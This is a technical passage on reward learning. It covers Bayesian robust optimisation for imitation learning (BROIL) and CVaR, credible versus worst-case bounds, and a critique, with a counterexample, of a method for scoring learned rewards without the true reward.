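Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the posterior to choose a policy as well as to evaluate one. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ · E[ ψ(π, r) ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ ψ(π, r) ],

where ψ is either the policy's return or its advantage over the expert, and CVaR averages ψ over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. Compare the policy with ten different losses to one that loses 0.7 under every reward. At α = 0.9, BROIL picks the steady policy unless λ exceeds about 0.93. With λ = 0 and α close to 1, the version that uses the advantage over the expert becomes the expert rule applied to the sampled rewards.

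Optimising value at risk is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. Optimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead is a linear programme when states and actions are finite and the learner knows the dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and unknown dynamics.

In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace ageing machine parts, with a small risk of very costly damage. The policy with the best average performance never replaced them. BROIL with λ = 0 always replaced the oldest parts and sometimes replaced younger ones. In a grid world, a single demonstration avoided red cells but did not show how bad they were. The expert-relative version of BROIL avoided the red cells completely at λ = 0 and took a shortcut through them at λ = 1. It outperformed two earlier methods on both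 average performance and CVaR, but the comparison used the posterior in place of a true reward, so it did not test whether the posterior was right. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

### Credible bounds and worst-case bounds

A 95% credible bound holds with posterior probability 95%, given the data and the prior. If rewards were drawn from the prior, such bounds would hold in 95% of cases overall, but for a particular reward they could fail nearly every time. A frequentist bound must keep its failure rate below δ for every reward in the class.

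The difference is largest for a feature that the data do not test. Suppose the learned policy uses such a feature one more time than the expert does, and the feature's weight w lies between −1 and 1. The loss is then −w, so the worst case is 1. A uniform prior gives a 95% credible bound of 0.9, while a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 gives 0.16. More labels of the same kind change none of these numbers. Readers should therefore check how much a credible bound changes under another reasonable prior. The prior matters much less for features that the data test thoroughly.

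### Judging a learned reward without the true one

Training a policy on a learned reward is an expensive way to judge the reward, and poor training can make a good reward look bad. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a score that requires neither this training nor the true reward. They assume that an optimal expert produced all the preferred trajectories and that a single worse policy produced all the rejected ones. Their method then works as follows:

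1. It clones the rejected trajectories to get a starting policy.
2. It estimates from the preferred trajectories how much the expert would earn after each action.
3. It repeatedly shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, which gives a sequence of policies ending at the expert.
4. It simulates these policies, ranks them by the candidate reward and measures how well this ranking agrees with their order in the sequence.

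The score is a rank correlation, so it lies between −1 and 1. If five policies are ranked correctly except for one swapped neighbouring pair, the score is 0.9. Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier measures in grid worlds and continuous control.

They also claim that every shift improves the policy, but a shift can make it worse. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0.5 or a bold one that leads to a second choice, worth 1 if made correctly and 0 otherwise. The starting policy takes the bold action half of the time and then chooses correctly 1% of the time, so its return is 0.255. The expert would earn 1 after the bold action, so the update makes that action more likely. With a step-size parameter of 1, the updated policy takes the bold action 62% of the time but then chooses correctly only 2.7% of the time, so its return falls to 0.205. The score would then penalise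 the true reward for ranking these two policies correctly.

The assumption of an optimal expert also conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model, under which labellers sometimes prefer the worse trajectory. The score depends only on the order of policies between the rejected behaviour and the expert's. A reward could therefore score perfectly and still give a huge bonus to behaviour that none of those policies shows.
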